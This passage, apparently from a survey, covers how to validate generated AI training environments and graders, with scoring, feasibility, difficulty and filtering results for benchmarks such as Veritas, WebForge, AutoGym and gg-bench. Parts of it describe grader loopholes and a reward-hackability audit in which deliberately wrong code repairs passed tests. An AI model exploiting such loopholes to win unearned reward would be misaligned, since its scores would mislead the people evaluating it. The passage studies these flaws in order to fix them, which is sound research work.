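Giving partial credit requires deciding how much each partial success is worth. In the earlier burger example, an agent that did nothing got half the reward for leaving out the onions. In WebForge's wedding plan, the grading rules contradict each other. An answer with the correct code and total gets full credit for any date from May 15 to 19, but only 75% for a valid date that isn't a Saturday. Friday, May 15, fits both rules. The main WebForge results report only whether each answer was correct, so this contradiction may not have affected them.

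Scores that build up during a game also need a maximum if researchers want to compare different games. Half of AutoEnv's final 36 environments give rewards of this kind, and the other half give 1 for success and 0 for failure. AutoEnv calculates:

normalized score = R / R̂_max

R is the candidate's reward, and R̂_max is the validator's estimate of the highest possible reward on that level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that candidates occasionally find a strategy whose reward exceeds this estimate, so they score above 100%.

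Suppose the estimated maximum in a farming game is 40 coins, but the best possible strategy earns 50. A candidate that earns all 50 scores 125%, and a score above 100% shows that the estimate is wrong. A candidate that earns 25 scores 62.5%, which looks normal even though it earned only half of what was possible. An estimate that is too high is harder to notice, because it lowers every score and never pushes one above 100%.

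Capping scores at 100% would hide the error in R̂_max without correcting the other scores. In a small game, a search program can try every possible sequence of actions and find the true maximum. In a larger one, researchers can publish the raw rewards and describe R̂_max as the result of a known strategy. A score of 125% then means that the candidate earned 25% more than that strategy. An error in R̂_max doesn't change the order of candidates on a single level, but it can change their order when researchers average scores across levels.

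### Running generated tests on a reference solution

Graders for programming tasks are usually sets of tests that run the candidate's code. If a test rejects the reference solution, either the test or the solution is wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used this check to measure how often model-written tests were faulty.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong repairs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong repair passed the official tests. A model then wrote additional tests for 11 tasks that needed stronger ones. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed.

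Some of the tests were based on a misunderstanding of the software. One required `escape()` to turn codes for special characters back into ordinary characters, but that function does the reverse. Another supplied two conflicting values for the username, which made Python stop with an error. A candidate with a correct repair would have failed both tests.

A judge model had missed these problems. It read the new tests without running them and rated 10 of the 11 tasks as adequately tested. After Rajan removed the tests that the reference solution failed, only three tasks had adequate tests. Letting the test-writing model try again raised the number to nine, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt asking for different kinds of test.

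The 61.9% comes from a small group of difficult tasks, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But running a test on a known solution takes little effort, and the judge's opinion was a poor substitute. Even in the improved procedure, the judge decided whether each new test would catch the wrong repair. Rajan already had those wrong repairs, so running the tests on them would have been more reliable.

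A test that accepts the reference solution can still be faulty, because it may accept everything or accept only that solution. Finding these faults requires other runs already known to be correct or incorrect.

### Veritas: known right and wrong runs

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system that writes graders automatically, mainly for AI systems that improve themselves by learning from their own attempts. To evaluate it, they needed existing graders they could trust, so they first tested those. They used four kinds of run, which correspond closely to the four requirements for a winning condition:

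| Run | How to make it | Right verdict | Requirement it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Leave the environment as it is | Fail | False at the start |
| Reference solution | Carry out the known solution | Pass | Reachable |
| Equivalent | Add a harmless step, such as looking up a record | Pass | True for every valid solution |
| Near miss | Leave out a step, or slightly change one value | Fail | False for every invalid solution |

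The researchers also deleted individual checks from some graders to see whether any run's verdict changed. If none did, the runs were not testing that check. They repeated the runs three times to find unstable verdicts, and people examined every unexpected result to decide whether the run or the grader was at fault. Only two of the four main benchmarks went through every step.

They confirmed faults in the official graders of six benchmarks:

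| Benchmark | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | 57 of 146 tasks: 33 accept a near miss, and 24 can't tell a correct final database from an untouched one |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong run or reject a right one |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a repair with one block of changes missing |
| MCP-Atlas | Of 500 tasks, 72 get different verdicts for identical answers, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
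| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 33 tasks accept a faulty result |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 3 of 39 tasks accept a faulty result |

τ²-bench still had the problem that Zhu and colleagues had found in τ-bench the year before. In 23 of the 24 tasks where the database should stay the same, the grader required nothing else, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks when every transaction went to "unknown customer".

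These numbers aren't error rates for real agents. A grader may accept a near miss that no agent would produce, and some benchmarks were tested more thoroughly than others. But most of the confirmed faults involved accepting wrong work, so scores from hand-written graders seem more likely to be too high than too low.

Veritas writes its own graders without seeing a reference solution or any attempt at the task. It gives a coding agent three kinds of help:

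- A list of the evidence that the grader will be able to read. If the database can settle a question, the grader must use it rather than the conversation. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the grader leaves it unchecked.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for requirements that the task doesn't state.
- Nine principles for writing graders. For example, a run that does nothing must fail, a correct run must pass even if it looks different from the expected one, and each check should be as loose as it can be while still catching wrong runs.

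In one banking task, an agent had to verify a customer's identity and record the check. An ordinary coding agent wrote a grader that accepted a conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth, even when the database had no record of the check. The Veritas grader read the database and failed the run.

One scientific task required a program that finds damage on a metal plate from sound signals. It came with a placeholder program that always returned the center of the plate. The ordinary agent's grader checked only that each answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas grader generated its own test data by simulating damage at three known points, and the placeholder failed. As with AutoGym, the right answers were certain because the grader had constructed the test cases.

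Zhang and colleagues measured how often the new graders agreed with the official verdicts that had survived their tests, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that agree, and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. If two graders each pass half of all runs and agree on 90%, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. The researchers counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.

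When all the agents used GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents. It also led by 0.03 to 0.08 on the other three benchmarks that check the results of running a task. These leads are small, given that two runs of one ordinary agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

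The principles for writing graders mattered most. Without them, Veritas fell from 0.79 to 0.25 on τ²-bench, below the same coding agent with no help (0.56). It used the list of evidence and the library of rules it still had to write more checks, and those checks rejected more correct runs.

False fails were a problem even with the principles. On Terminal-Bench, the graders from Veritas rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and missing verdicts explain little of the shortfall. A test with such graders would greatly underrate good agents.

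Veritas can't check its graders against a reference solution because it was designed for tasks that don't have one. Generated environments usually have one, since the author model can write a solution along with the task. Running that solution through the grader would expose many of these false fails before any candidate took the test.

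## Checking that an environment works before it is used

A generated program can crash, set a goal that nobody can reach, or apply rules that differ from the ones the candidate reads. The validator is the code, model or person that looks for such faults and decides whether an environment is fit for use. Li and colleagues divide this quality control into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world, and they consider the methods for correctness the best developed. Among these methods, starting the program takes a second but rules out very few faults, while having people play it takes hours and can reveal faults that no program would detect. It makes sense to run the quick checks first and have people play only the environments that pass.

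### Whether the program runs and the game ends

For gg-bench, Verma and colleagues created each game, checked the size of its numerical observation and called `render`. They also discarded games whose action space contained Python's power operator, because such games can have too many possible moves to make training an opponent practical. In a word game, for example, the number of possible moves multiplies with every extra letter. In AutoEnv, Zhang and colleagues had an agent play each environment briefly, and 90 of 100 ran without trouble. An environment that passes this check can still have a door that opens without its key, or a bug that crashes the game on the winning move.

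Random play explores more of the code. Verma and colleagues had random players choose from `valid_moves` and removed any game that raised an error on a move it had listed as legal. This check can't detect legal moves missing from the list, because the players never try them. Random players also seldom get far in a task with several steps. In the key-and-door game, a player choosing randomly among the five commands has a 1.7% chance of reaching the hall within six actions. If entering the hall crashed the program, 100 such games would miss the bug about 18% of the time.

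Some of o1's games never ended, often because the code for applying moves or detecting a win was wrong. Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play the games and removed those that took more than 100 moves or 1.5 hours. They also removed games with an error rate above 20%, which still allows games that sometimes fail. The move limit, on the other hand, can remove a long game that works correctly. And a game with a built-in limit, such as the 40 steps in AutoEnv's Connect Four, always ends, so passing this check is no evidence that anyone can win it.

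### Whether anyone can win

Verma and colleagues required that, in each game, one saved version of the trained player beat another in more than 80% of matches. Of the 1,000 games, 126 met this and every earlier requirement. In those games, the better player won 91% of the time on average. Each win shows that the program's winning condition can be reached.

The wins are weaker evidence that skill matters. Each pair of versions played six matches, so the winner needed at least five. If a game were a pure coin toss, one player or the other would do this 22% of the time. Four saved versions make six pairs, so the chance that at least one pair looks lopsided is:

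1 − (50/64)⁶ ≈ 77%

With 30 matches per pair, the figure would be about 0.2%. This matters for gg-bench because chance is the core mechanic in about 12% of the surviving games.

The trained players also can't reveal a mismatch with the rulebook, because they never read it. Suppose the program for Number Duel declared the wrong player the winner, so that losing all your numbers won the game. The players would learn to lose their numbers, one would get better at it than the other, and the game would pass.

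The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20.3% of the collection to 36.7%, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. These shares imply that about 23% of the number games passed, but only 4% of the combat games. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are the easiest to program and that winning and losing are harder to define in combat games. A low yield therefore wastes games and leaves a test that covers mainly what the author model can program reliably.

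A more direct way to show that a task has a solution is to run one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, generate command-line tasks for training. A model rewrites an existing task's instructions, data files, reference solution, tests and container (an isolated computer environment) together. The system first checks for problems such as missing files, unsafe paths and overlap with evaluation tasks. It then builds the container, runs the reference solution and applies the tests:

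accept the task if G(S(E₀)) = 1, and otherwise reject it

Here E₀ is the fresh environment, S(E₀) is its state after the reference solution has run, and G is the grader's reward. The system needed 1.9 to 2.9 attempts per accepted task, depending on the prompting method.

The rule establishes that the parts agree with each other, as Wu and colleagues point out. But one model writes them all, so the same mistake can appear in both the solution and the tests. If the instructions ask for a list with the newest file first, and both the solution and the tests put the oldest first, the solution earns full reward and a correct candidate fails. The published procedure also doesn't run the tests on the untouched container, where they should fail, so it can miss tests that accept everything.

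### Replaying solutions in a real browser

For WebForge, Yuan and colleagues run each stored solution in the same kind of browser that candidates use, because some faults appear only when a browser displays the page. A validator model checks the reasoning behind the stored answer, carries out the solution within 50 actions and compares the result with that answer. If the same action fails three times in a row, the model marks the task as unsolvable.

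Of 1,260 tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed. The rate was highest for finding information (88.9%) and lowest for consumer transactions (63.9%), which often involve long sequences of forms. Difficulty had less effect, with 71.7% of the easiest tasks and 69.8% of the hardest passing.

Yuan and colleagues also removed earlier stages of the process to see how the pass rate changed:

| Second model revises the plan | Refinement agent repairs the site | Tasks that passed |
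|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.4% |
| No | Yes | 59.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 74.1% |

The first two figures come from 210 tasks and the last from all 1,260. The gain from revising plans is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gain from repairing sites is 17 tasks out of 210, which could be partly due to chance. Most of the measured benefit came from correcting the plan before any website was built.

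A site can pass and still have faults, because the validator has the solution and can work around them. In the wedding task, the validator had trouble with the misread date. The review page showed a total of $7,920, but the validator had the correct total of $11,440, so it kept trying until the price updated, and the task passed.

A candidate might also notice the wrong date, but it has no correct total to compare with and could use many of its 50 actions on the form. Yuan and colleagues treat the episode as a realistic test of recovering from errors, but it could equally be a bug that the validator should have reported. A stricter procedure would reject, or at least flag, any task in which the validator has to depart from the stored solution.

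Other tasks in the finished benchmark are also worth rechecking. Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations on the 934 tasks, and 107 tasks went unsolved by all of them. Most of these (69) are at the hardest level, where failure may reflect real difficulty. But 15 are at the easiest level, where on average about ten of the 14 configurations solved each task.

### Whether the code follows the rulebook

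The ten gg-bench games that Verma and colleagues compared with their rulebooks by hand all matched. If a share p of all the games were faulty, the chance of choosing ten good ones at random would be (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest defect rate that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten correct games out of ten are therefore compatible with a defect rate of about 26%, or roughly 30 faulty games in the benchmark. The true rate may well be much lower. Larger samples give tighter limits:

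| Games checked, all correct | Highest defect rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of games checked. The formula assumes a very large collection, so a benchmark of 126 games needs slightly fewer checks. It also assumes reviewers notice every fault in the games they examine. If they notice only 80%, finding no faults in ten games is compatible with a defect rate as high as 32%.

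### What people add

People can find faults in an environment before anyone writes its code. Of the 100 themes that Zhang and colleagues used in AutoEnv, 90 became programs that ran, 87 of those produced valid levels, and 65 also passed a comparison between a weak and a strong model. Of the 25 themes that a person had reviewed, 20 (80%) passed all three checks, compared with 45 (60%) of the 75 that no one had reviewed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to fewer inconsistent rules, which fits WebForge's gain from revising plans. With groups this small, a gap of this size would appear about 7% of the time even if the review had no effect.

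People can test a game by playing it with only the instructions that a candidate gets. They may notice that a rule is ambiguous or that a legal move is missing, neither of which raises an error. But people tend to fill gaps with common sense, so a game that they understand may still leave out something a candidate needs. They may also miss problems with the candidate's interface, such as alert boxes that block an automated browser. People's time is expensive, so they usually try only a few routes.

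### Defects in 500 generated websites

How common are these faults when nobody checks? Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 unchecked websites that a language model had generated for training. The sites covered shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, and came with 6,842 tasks. They had an average of 12.4 defects each, and 4.9 of these made a task impossible. The researchers divided the defects into four types:

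| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A page, link or control is missing | The link to the checkout leads nowhere |
| Semantic | The content is invalid or implausible | A price reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | Two pages disagree | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | A necessary step is impossible | Nobody can click "Add to cart" |

Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to block a task, so the number of defects is a poor guide to whether a site is usable.

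A search program like AutoWebWorld's checked each task by trying longer and longer sequences of actions, up to a fixed number of steps. A task counted as feasible if any sequence met the winning condition, and only 48.6% of the tasks passed. The search could wrongly reject a task with a solution longer than the limit.

The researchers then repaired the sites in a loop:

1. Fixed rules check that every page is reachable, every link has a target, and the pages and database use matching fields.
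2. Four GPT-4 verifiers look for the four types of defect. Each report includes the location, the evidence, the severity and the verifier's confidence.
3. A report can prompt another verifier to look again. A broken link, for example, leads the feasibility verifier to recheck the tasks that need it.
4. The system merges duplicate reports and accepts those with high enough confidence or severity.
5. It repairs the most important defect, rechecks the surrounding pages and tasks, and continues with the next.

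When several verifiers report the same defect d, the system averages their confidence:

conf(d) = Σ ω_j c_j(d) / Σ ω_j

Here c_j(d) is the confidence of verifier j, ω_j is a weight for that verifier's reliability, and the sums include only the verifiers that reported the defect. A second report of the same defect can therefore lower its score, even though the two verifiers agree. One verifier with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9, but if an equally reliable verifier also reports the defect with a confidence of 0.7, the score falls to 0.8.

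The order of repairs depends on a second score:

score(d) = λ₁ · severity + λ₂ · log(1 + dependents) + λ₃ · scope − λ₄ · cost

"Dependents" are defects that the system can't repair until it has repaired this one, "scope" is the number of pages and tasks affected, and the λ values are fixed weights. The system considers only defects whose prerequisites it has already repaired.

One shop shows why several kinds of check are necessary. The task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, and the site had four faults:

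- The shop had no working route to the cart. A link check can find this.
- The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. Comparing the pages reveals the conflict, and the system copied the database price of $24.99 everywhere.
- "Add to cart" changed the page but not the stored cart. The page looks right, so someone has to inspect the database after the click.
- The winning condition required an order marked as placed, but no button could place one. Every link could work and the task would still be impossible.

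After the repairs, a candidate could search for the mouse, open its page, add it to the cart, check out and reach the confirmation page. The repaired price is consistent, but the process does not establish that $24.99 was the intended price.

Three rounds of repair cut the average from 12.4 defects to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. The final figures were 3.3 defects and 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with simpler ones on the same sites:

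| Checks used | Defects per site | Defects that block a task | Feasible tasks | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 6.2 | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Five GPT-4 checks with a majority vote | 5.8 | 2.1 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| AutoGen, a general system of cooperating models | 5.1 | 1.6 | 88.7% | 89.2% |
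| The full method | 3.3 | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules on their own made the sites harder for people to use, even though slightly more of the tasks became feasible. Of the defects the rules reported, 96.1% were real, but the rules found only 39.4% of all defects. Only 71.8% of the repairs based on the rules removed the defect without creating another serious one. Bad repairs may explain why the sites became harder to use. For example, a new page can satisfy a link check and still lead a visitor to a dead end. The result may also be partly due to chance.

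The full method took 18 minutes per site, compared with 35 for the majority vote and 28 for AutoGen. When Zhang and colleagues limited it to about as many tokens as the single verifier used, it still made 87.4% of the tasks feasible, so its advantage didn't come only from using GPT-4 more. Removing the feasibility verifier from the full method lowered the share of feasible tasks to 75.6%, so much of the benefit came from trying to complete the tasks.

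The search program helped guide the repairs, so its estimate that 94.8% of tasks were feasible could be too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested 720 tasks with a separately written search program, which found 92.9% feasible. They also replayed 240 of the tasks themselves and completed 91.7%. The researchers were checking their own system, but the three figures are close.

The original defect count is less certain. In a manual review of 80 unchecked sites, the researchers found 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site. This is well above the average of 12.4 found automatically, perhaps because people noticed more defects or because the manual review used more categories.

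Some tasks on the repaired sites remain infeasible, so even a perfect candidate could score only about 92 to 95% on a test built from them. Anyone using the sites for evaluation should first remove those tasks.

### AutoGym's certification audit

Noronha and colleagues checked AutoGym's tasks individually and then audited the collection. After repairs, they kept 297 of 350 tasks in an easier set of office tasks and 280 in a harder set. Human inspectors confirmed that, for each of these tasks, the candidate could reach the answer with the access it had, the misleading details left at least one valid route open, and the grader's criteria matched the meaning of the task. The last check is especially valuable because replaying a solution can't establish that the criteria match the task.

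For the audit, a language model scored the harder set from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. The set scored highest for staying within the intended scope (92.7) and basing details on real sources (91.4). It scored 86 for realism of the environment, 80 for variety and 78 for realism of the tools. The tools lost points because they were imitations that differed from the real software, for example by giving each task its own database. The environments lost points mainly because some misleading details looked out of place.

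A second set of 92 tasks about dates and schedules scored higher on all seven criteria, with a score of 99 for the realism of its tools. Noronha and colleagues attribute the higher scores to its simpler environments, which have fewer people, objects and connections between sources.

The audit covers qualities that a replay can't measure, such as whether an office looks like a real one. But its score of 91.4 can't be used to estimate what share of the tasks are broken. One of the criteria is how easily the method can produce more tasks, which has no bearing on whether the existing ones are fair. The audit is more useful for finding weak areas, such as the imitation tools, than for deciding whether to keep a particular task.

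### A checklist for Number Duel

Number Duel shows how the checks fit together for a single game. The published example covers only successful attacks, in which the attacker's number is higher and the defender loses theirs. With this rule alone, nobody could win, because neither player could ever lose their highest number, N. The checklist therefore adds three assumed rules: the attacker loses their number if an attack fails or ties, captured numbers leave the game, and the players take turns attacking.

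| Check | What to do | Faults it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Start a game with N = 10. Confirm that each player has ten numbers and the observation has 21 entries, then play one round. | Anything that happens later in the game |
| Random play doesn't crash it | Play 1,000 random matches. After every round, confirm that exactly one number has gone and that the legal moves match the numbers each player has left. | Wrong rules that cause no error, and crashes that affect fewer than about 0.3% of random matches |
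| The game ends | Confirm that every match ends within 19 rounds, since there are 20 numbers and one disappears each round. | A game that declares the wrong winner |
| A solution exists | With N = 2, play the winning match described below, which comes from the rulebook. | Faults outside that match |
| The code matches the rules | For all 100 possible first rounds with N = 10, work out the result from the rulebook and compare. Confirm that answering 2 plays the number 3, and that the defender can't see the attacker's choice. | A rule that the tester misreads in the same way as the author model |
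| People can play it | Give two people only what a candidate receives. Have them write down the result they expect before each reveal. | Rare positions, and problems with the candidate's interface |

In the winning match, the first player attacks with 2 and the second defends with 1, so the second player loses the 1. The second player then has to attack with 2, and the first defends with 2. The attack ties, so the second player loses their last number and the match.

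Suppose o1 had written `>=` instead of `>` when comparing the two numbers, so that the attacker wins ties. The program would still run without crashing under random play, and every match would end within 19 rounds. Trained players would learn the wrong rule and could still beat one another, so the game could pass all of gg-bench's automatic filters.

The match from the rulebook would expose the mistake, because the first player would lose a number in the second round instead of winning. The comparison of first rounds would also expose it, in exactly the ten cases where both players choose the same number. But if a search program had found the winning match by exploring the faulty code, replaying that match would not expose the mistake. The expected results therefore have to be worked out from the rulebook, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the program. After correcting the mistake, the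 developer should run all six checks again, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

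## Difficulty and variety in generated environments

An environment can pass every check in the Number Duel list and still be a poor test, either because every candidate wins it or because it barely differs from many others in the collection. Developers can ask an author model for harder or more varied tasks, but the model doesn't always produce them.

### WebForge's seven difficulty scales

For WebForge, the planning models rate each task as easy, medium or hard on seven scales before any site exists:

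| Scale | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: page changes from start to finish | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Breadth: options to consider on one page | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Interaction: actions on one page | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Visual complexity | One simple chart or image | For example, two charts to compare |
| Information | The candidate has to scan for key facts | Long documents with key facts buried in them |
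| Reasoning | Simple arithmetic or filtering | Several steps, or finding the best option |
| Risk | Irreversible actions with clear warnings | Irreversible actions without obvious warnings |

A Level 1 task has no hard ratings and at most two medium ones. Level 2 requires at least two medium ratings and allows one hard rating, and Level 3 requires at least two of each. The wedding booking, with three hard ratings and four medium ones, is at Level 3. About a quarter of the 2,187 possible combinations of ratings fit no level. Even a task rated hard on all seven scales fits none, because it has no medium ratings.

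The ratings also describe the plan, and the finished site may differ. The wedding plan is rated medium for breadth partly because the search lists five venues, but only one of them has a working page on the finished site.

Even so, the overall levels predict performance well. Across the 14 model configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested, average success fell from 73.9% at Level 1 to 54.8% at Level 2 and 28.1% at Level 3.

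The separate scales are harder to interpret because they tend to rise together. The average correlation between two scales is about 0.5, and the correlation between depth and reasoning is 0.75. The rules cause some of this correlation, since a Level 3 task has to be hard in at least two ways.

Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 3 points on the visually easy tasks and 27 on the visually hard ones, which suggests that the visual ratings are accurate. But grouping the same tasks by reasoning difficulty gives almost the same pattern, with a fall of 4 points on the easy tasks and 23 on the hard ones. Removing images shouldn't make arithmetic harder, so tasks with hard reasoning probably also rely more on images.

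A better experiment would vary one scale and keep the other six fixed. WebForge lets users fix the ratings, but Yuan and colleagues didn't do so for the published benchmark. Fixing the ratings would also help with rare cases, such as the highest risk rating, which only 13 of the 934 tasks have. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 23.1% on those tasks represents three successes.

### AutoGym's controls

Noronha and colleagues control difficulty in AutoGym in three main ways. The first is the structure of the task, which affects the number of steps. A simple task needs one fact from one record. A harder one might require a chain of two to four searches, with the result of each used in the next, or a comparison of figures from several sources.

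The second control is how much the request leaves out, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the candidate has to find out whether too many students are dropping out of a course that faces an accreditation review. At 0.2, the request mentions the attrition numbers, the group of students and the accreditor. At 0.9, the whole request is "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?" The correct answer is the same in both cases, and the environment still contains every missing detail. But "ready" could also refer to staffing or paperwork, so a candidate might fail by answering a different but reasonable question.

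The third control is the number of misleading records and access restrictions. In one useful example, relying on the wrong record changes the answer. The task asks which elementary schools are below a district's target for completing evaluations on time. The current target is 85%, but an old policy gives 90% and a draft presentation gives 80%. The lowest five schools have rates of 72.7%, 77.8%, 80.0%, 83.3% and 84.6%, so a candidate that uses the draft target will report two schools instead of five.

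Noronha and colleagues generated office tasks in an easier and a harder setting:

| Control | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need one lookup | 50% | 10% |
| Tasks that need linked searches, several filters or a complete list | 30% | 40% |
| Tasks that combine sources or compare groups | 20% | 50% |
| Information left out of the request | 0–0.5 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Misleading details per task | 3–5 | 3–10 |
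| Maximum tool calls | 15 | 15 |

They compared the results with tasks written by human experts and tasks from Agent World Model, which generates training environments. All the tasks used the same seven tools. "Hard" again means an average score below 0.30 over eight attempts, and "easy" means at least 0.80.

| Tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Medium | Easy | Hard for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
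| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| AutoGym, easier setting | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% | 33.4% |
| AutoGym, harder setting | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |

The controls clearly had an effect, but several changed at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. For Opus, the harder setting mostly turned medium tasks into hard ones, and the share of easy tasks barely changed. The comparison with human experts is also somewhat uncertain. People reviewed the tasks from both generators, but Noronha and colleagues describe no similar review of the human-written set, so some of its 21.5% may be broken.

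### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

A candidate scores zero both on tasks that are too hard for it and on tasks that are broken. AutoGym's repairs show how often faults can look like difficulty. They cut the share of hard tasks in the harder setting from 57% to 39%, and the number that seemed hard for Opus fell from about 200 to about 109. Noronha and colleagues had dropped 70 tasks, but even if all 70 had seemed hard, about 20 others stopped seeming hard once they were repaired. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143, so faults had made at least 38 tasks seem harder than they were.

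Noronha and colleagues also argue that the remaining difficulty is real because the harder setting separates strong models from weak ones. In that setting, 70% of tasks were hard for gpt-oss-120b and only 39% for Opus. This is good evidence about the tasks that Opus solved and gpt-oss-120b didn't, but it is weak evidence about the tasks that both failed. The figures could still be 70% and 39% if every task in Opus's 39% were broken.

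Repeated attempts help, but eight are too few to settle the question. A candidate with a 31% chance of completing a task will still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Other kinds of evidence can separate the two cases more directly:

| Evidence | If the task is hard | If the task is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Any candidate succeeds, even once | Possible | Impossible, unless the grader gave a false pass |
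| The reference solution passes | Yes | No if the site or grader is faulty, but yes if the instructions leave out something essential |
| The candidate gets a hint or more steps | It often starts to succeed | It still fails if the site or grader is faulty |
| Several candidates fail | Often at different points | Often at the same point or with the same rejected answer |
| A person inspects the task | One answer is clearly right | Something is missing, or another answer is equally reasonable |

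Kar and colleagues show how much a model's score depends on the number of attempts and steps it is allowed. On the live-site test Online-Mind2Web, the model they trained completed 39.2% of tasks on one attempt, but 68.8% at least once in eight attempts. It could therefore complete about half of the tasks it would fail on a single attempt, although eight attempts also give a grader eight chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake. Halving the limit from 30 steps to 15 cut the single-attempt score to 32.6%, so changing the step limit is also a way to adjust difficulty.

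Inspecting tasks is most practical when only a few are in doubt. AutoGym's set of 92 tasks about dates and schedules targeted weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b, and all but ten were easy for Opus. Noronha and colleagues inspected those ten and found no faults. The difficulty came from things like converting time zones and detecting overlapping appointments.

A memory-matching game in AutoEnv may be impossible to win. Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored zero on it. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote DeepSeek's instructions and the code that runs it in eight different ways, and the model still scored zero every time. They describe the game as challenging, but an unwinnable game would produce the same scores. A single recorded win would show that the game can be won.

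### Did reversed meanings make AutoEnv's games easier?

Difficulty can also come from a feature that the test's designers didn't intend to vary. AutoEnv's eight environments with reversed meanings were supposed to be harder than the 28 ordinary ones, but models scored about six points higher on them. Reversing only the display of ordinary environments cut performance by 68.8%, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the author model had built the original eight as simpler games.

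Some of the published data support this. The reversed environments have fewer lines of code on average (414, compared with 469) and slightly fewer actions. However, six of the eight hide part of the state, compared with 15 of the other 28. Models generally do worse when part of the state is hidden, so this difference can't explain the higher scores.

The 68.8% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three environments:

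- In a search for a fragile point in an electromagnetic field, the researchers flipped the displayed field strengths, so that 3 became 0 and 2 became 1. They warned Gemini that meanings might be reversed. It often suspected the reversal but averaged only 26.7%.
- In a simplified treasure hunt, they swapped the symbols for walls and open floor. Gemini worked out the swap after walking through an apparent wall, but it searched poorly and never found the treasure.
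- In a picture-completion task, they replaced each color number with 15 minus that number. Gemini kept copying the displayed numbers and scored 8.6%.

Gemini had understood the reversal, so its zero in the treasure hunt was at least partly due to poor exploration. The original gap could also be due to chance, since it was only six points between a group of 8 environments and a group of 28, and scores vary widely between environments. DeepSeek's ranged from 0 to 66% on six AutoEnv environments. Giving the eight reversed environments ordinary names would be a more direct test. If they are simpler games, models should then score well above the 40.7% they averaged with the reversed names.

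### Which games survive filtering

Even if an author model writes a varied collection, the filters can make it less varied. Verma and colleagues had o1 propose categories for the games in gg-bench and o3-mini sort the games into them, before and after filtering:

| Type of game | Share of the 1,000 games | Share of the 126 survivors | Implied pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 3.5% | 13.3% | 48% |
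| Number | 20.3% | 36.7% | 23% |
| Chance | 6.9% | 11.7% | 21% |
| Board | 33.2% | 27.6% | 10% |
| Combat | 31.1% | 9.4% | 4% |

A combat game was thus about 12 times less likely to survive than a card game. Games about completing a pattern almost disappeared.

This can change a candidate's score even if every remaining game works perfectly. A model that wins 50% of number games and 20% of all others would average 26% on the original mix of games and 31% on the filtered one.

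Filters that use candidates' scores have a more direct effect. Zhang and colleagues removed AutoEnv environments in which GPT-4o-mini consistently beat DeepSeek-V3.1, because they expected DeepSeek to be better. From the 65 that remained, they chose 36, leaving out those that seemed too easy or too hard. They had thus partly selected for difficulty and for separation between models, yet they cite the spread of scores, from 12% to 49%, as evidence that the set has both qualities. They could also have removed an environment as unreliable when it had exposed a real weakness in DeepSeek.

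Filters can also let through games that require no skill. In Divide and Conquer, the prime-factor game, whoever reduces the shared number to 1 wins. Each turn removes exactly one prime factor, so the starting number determines how long the game lasts. Since 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, a game starting at 60 always takes four turns, and the second player wins whichever factors the players choose. A candidate's result then depends only on whether it goes first and whether it makes legal moves.

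### When GPT-4o wrote the games

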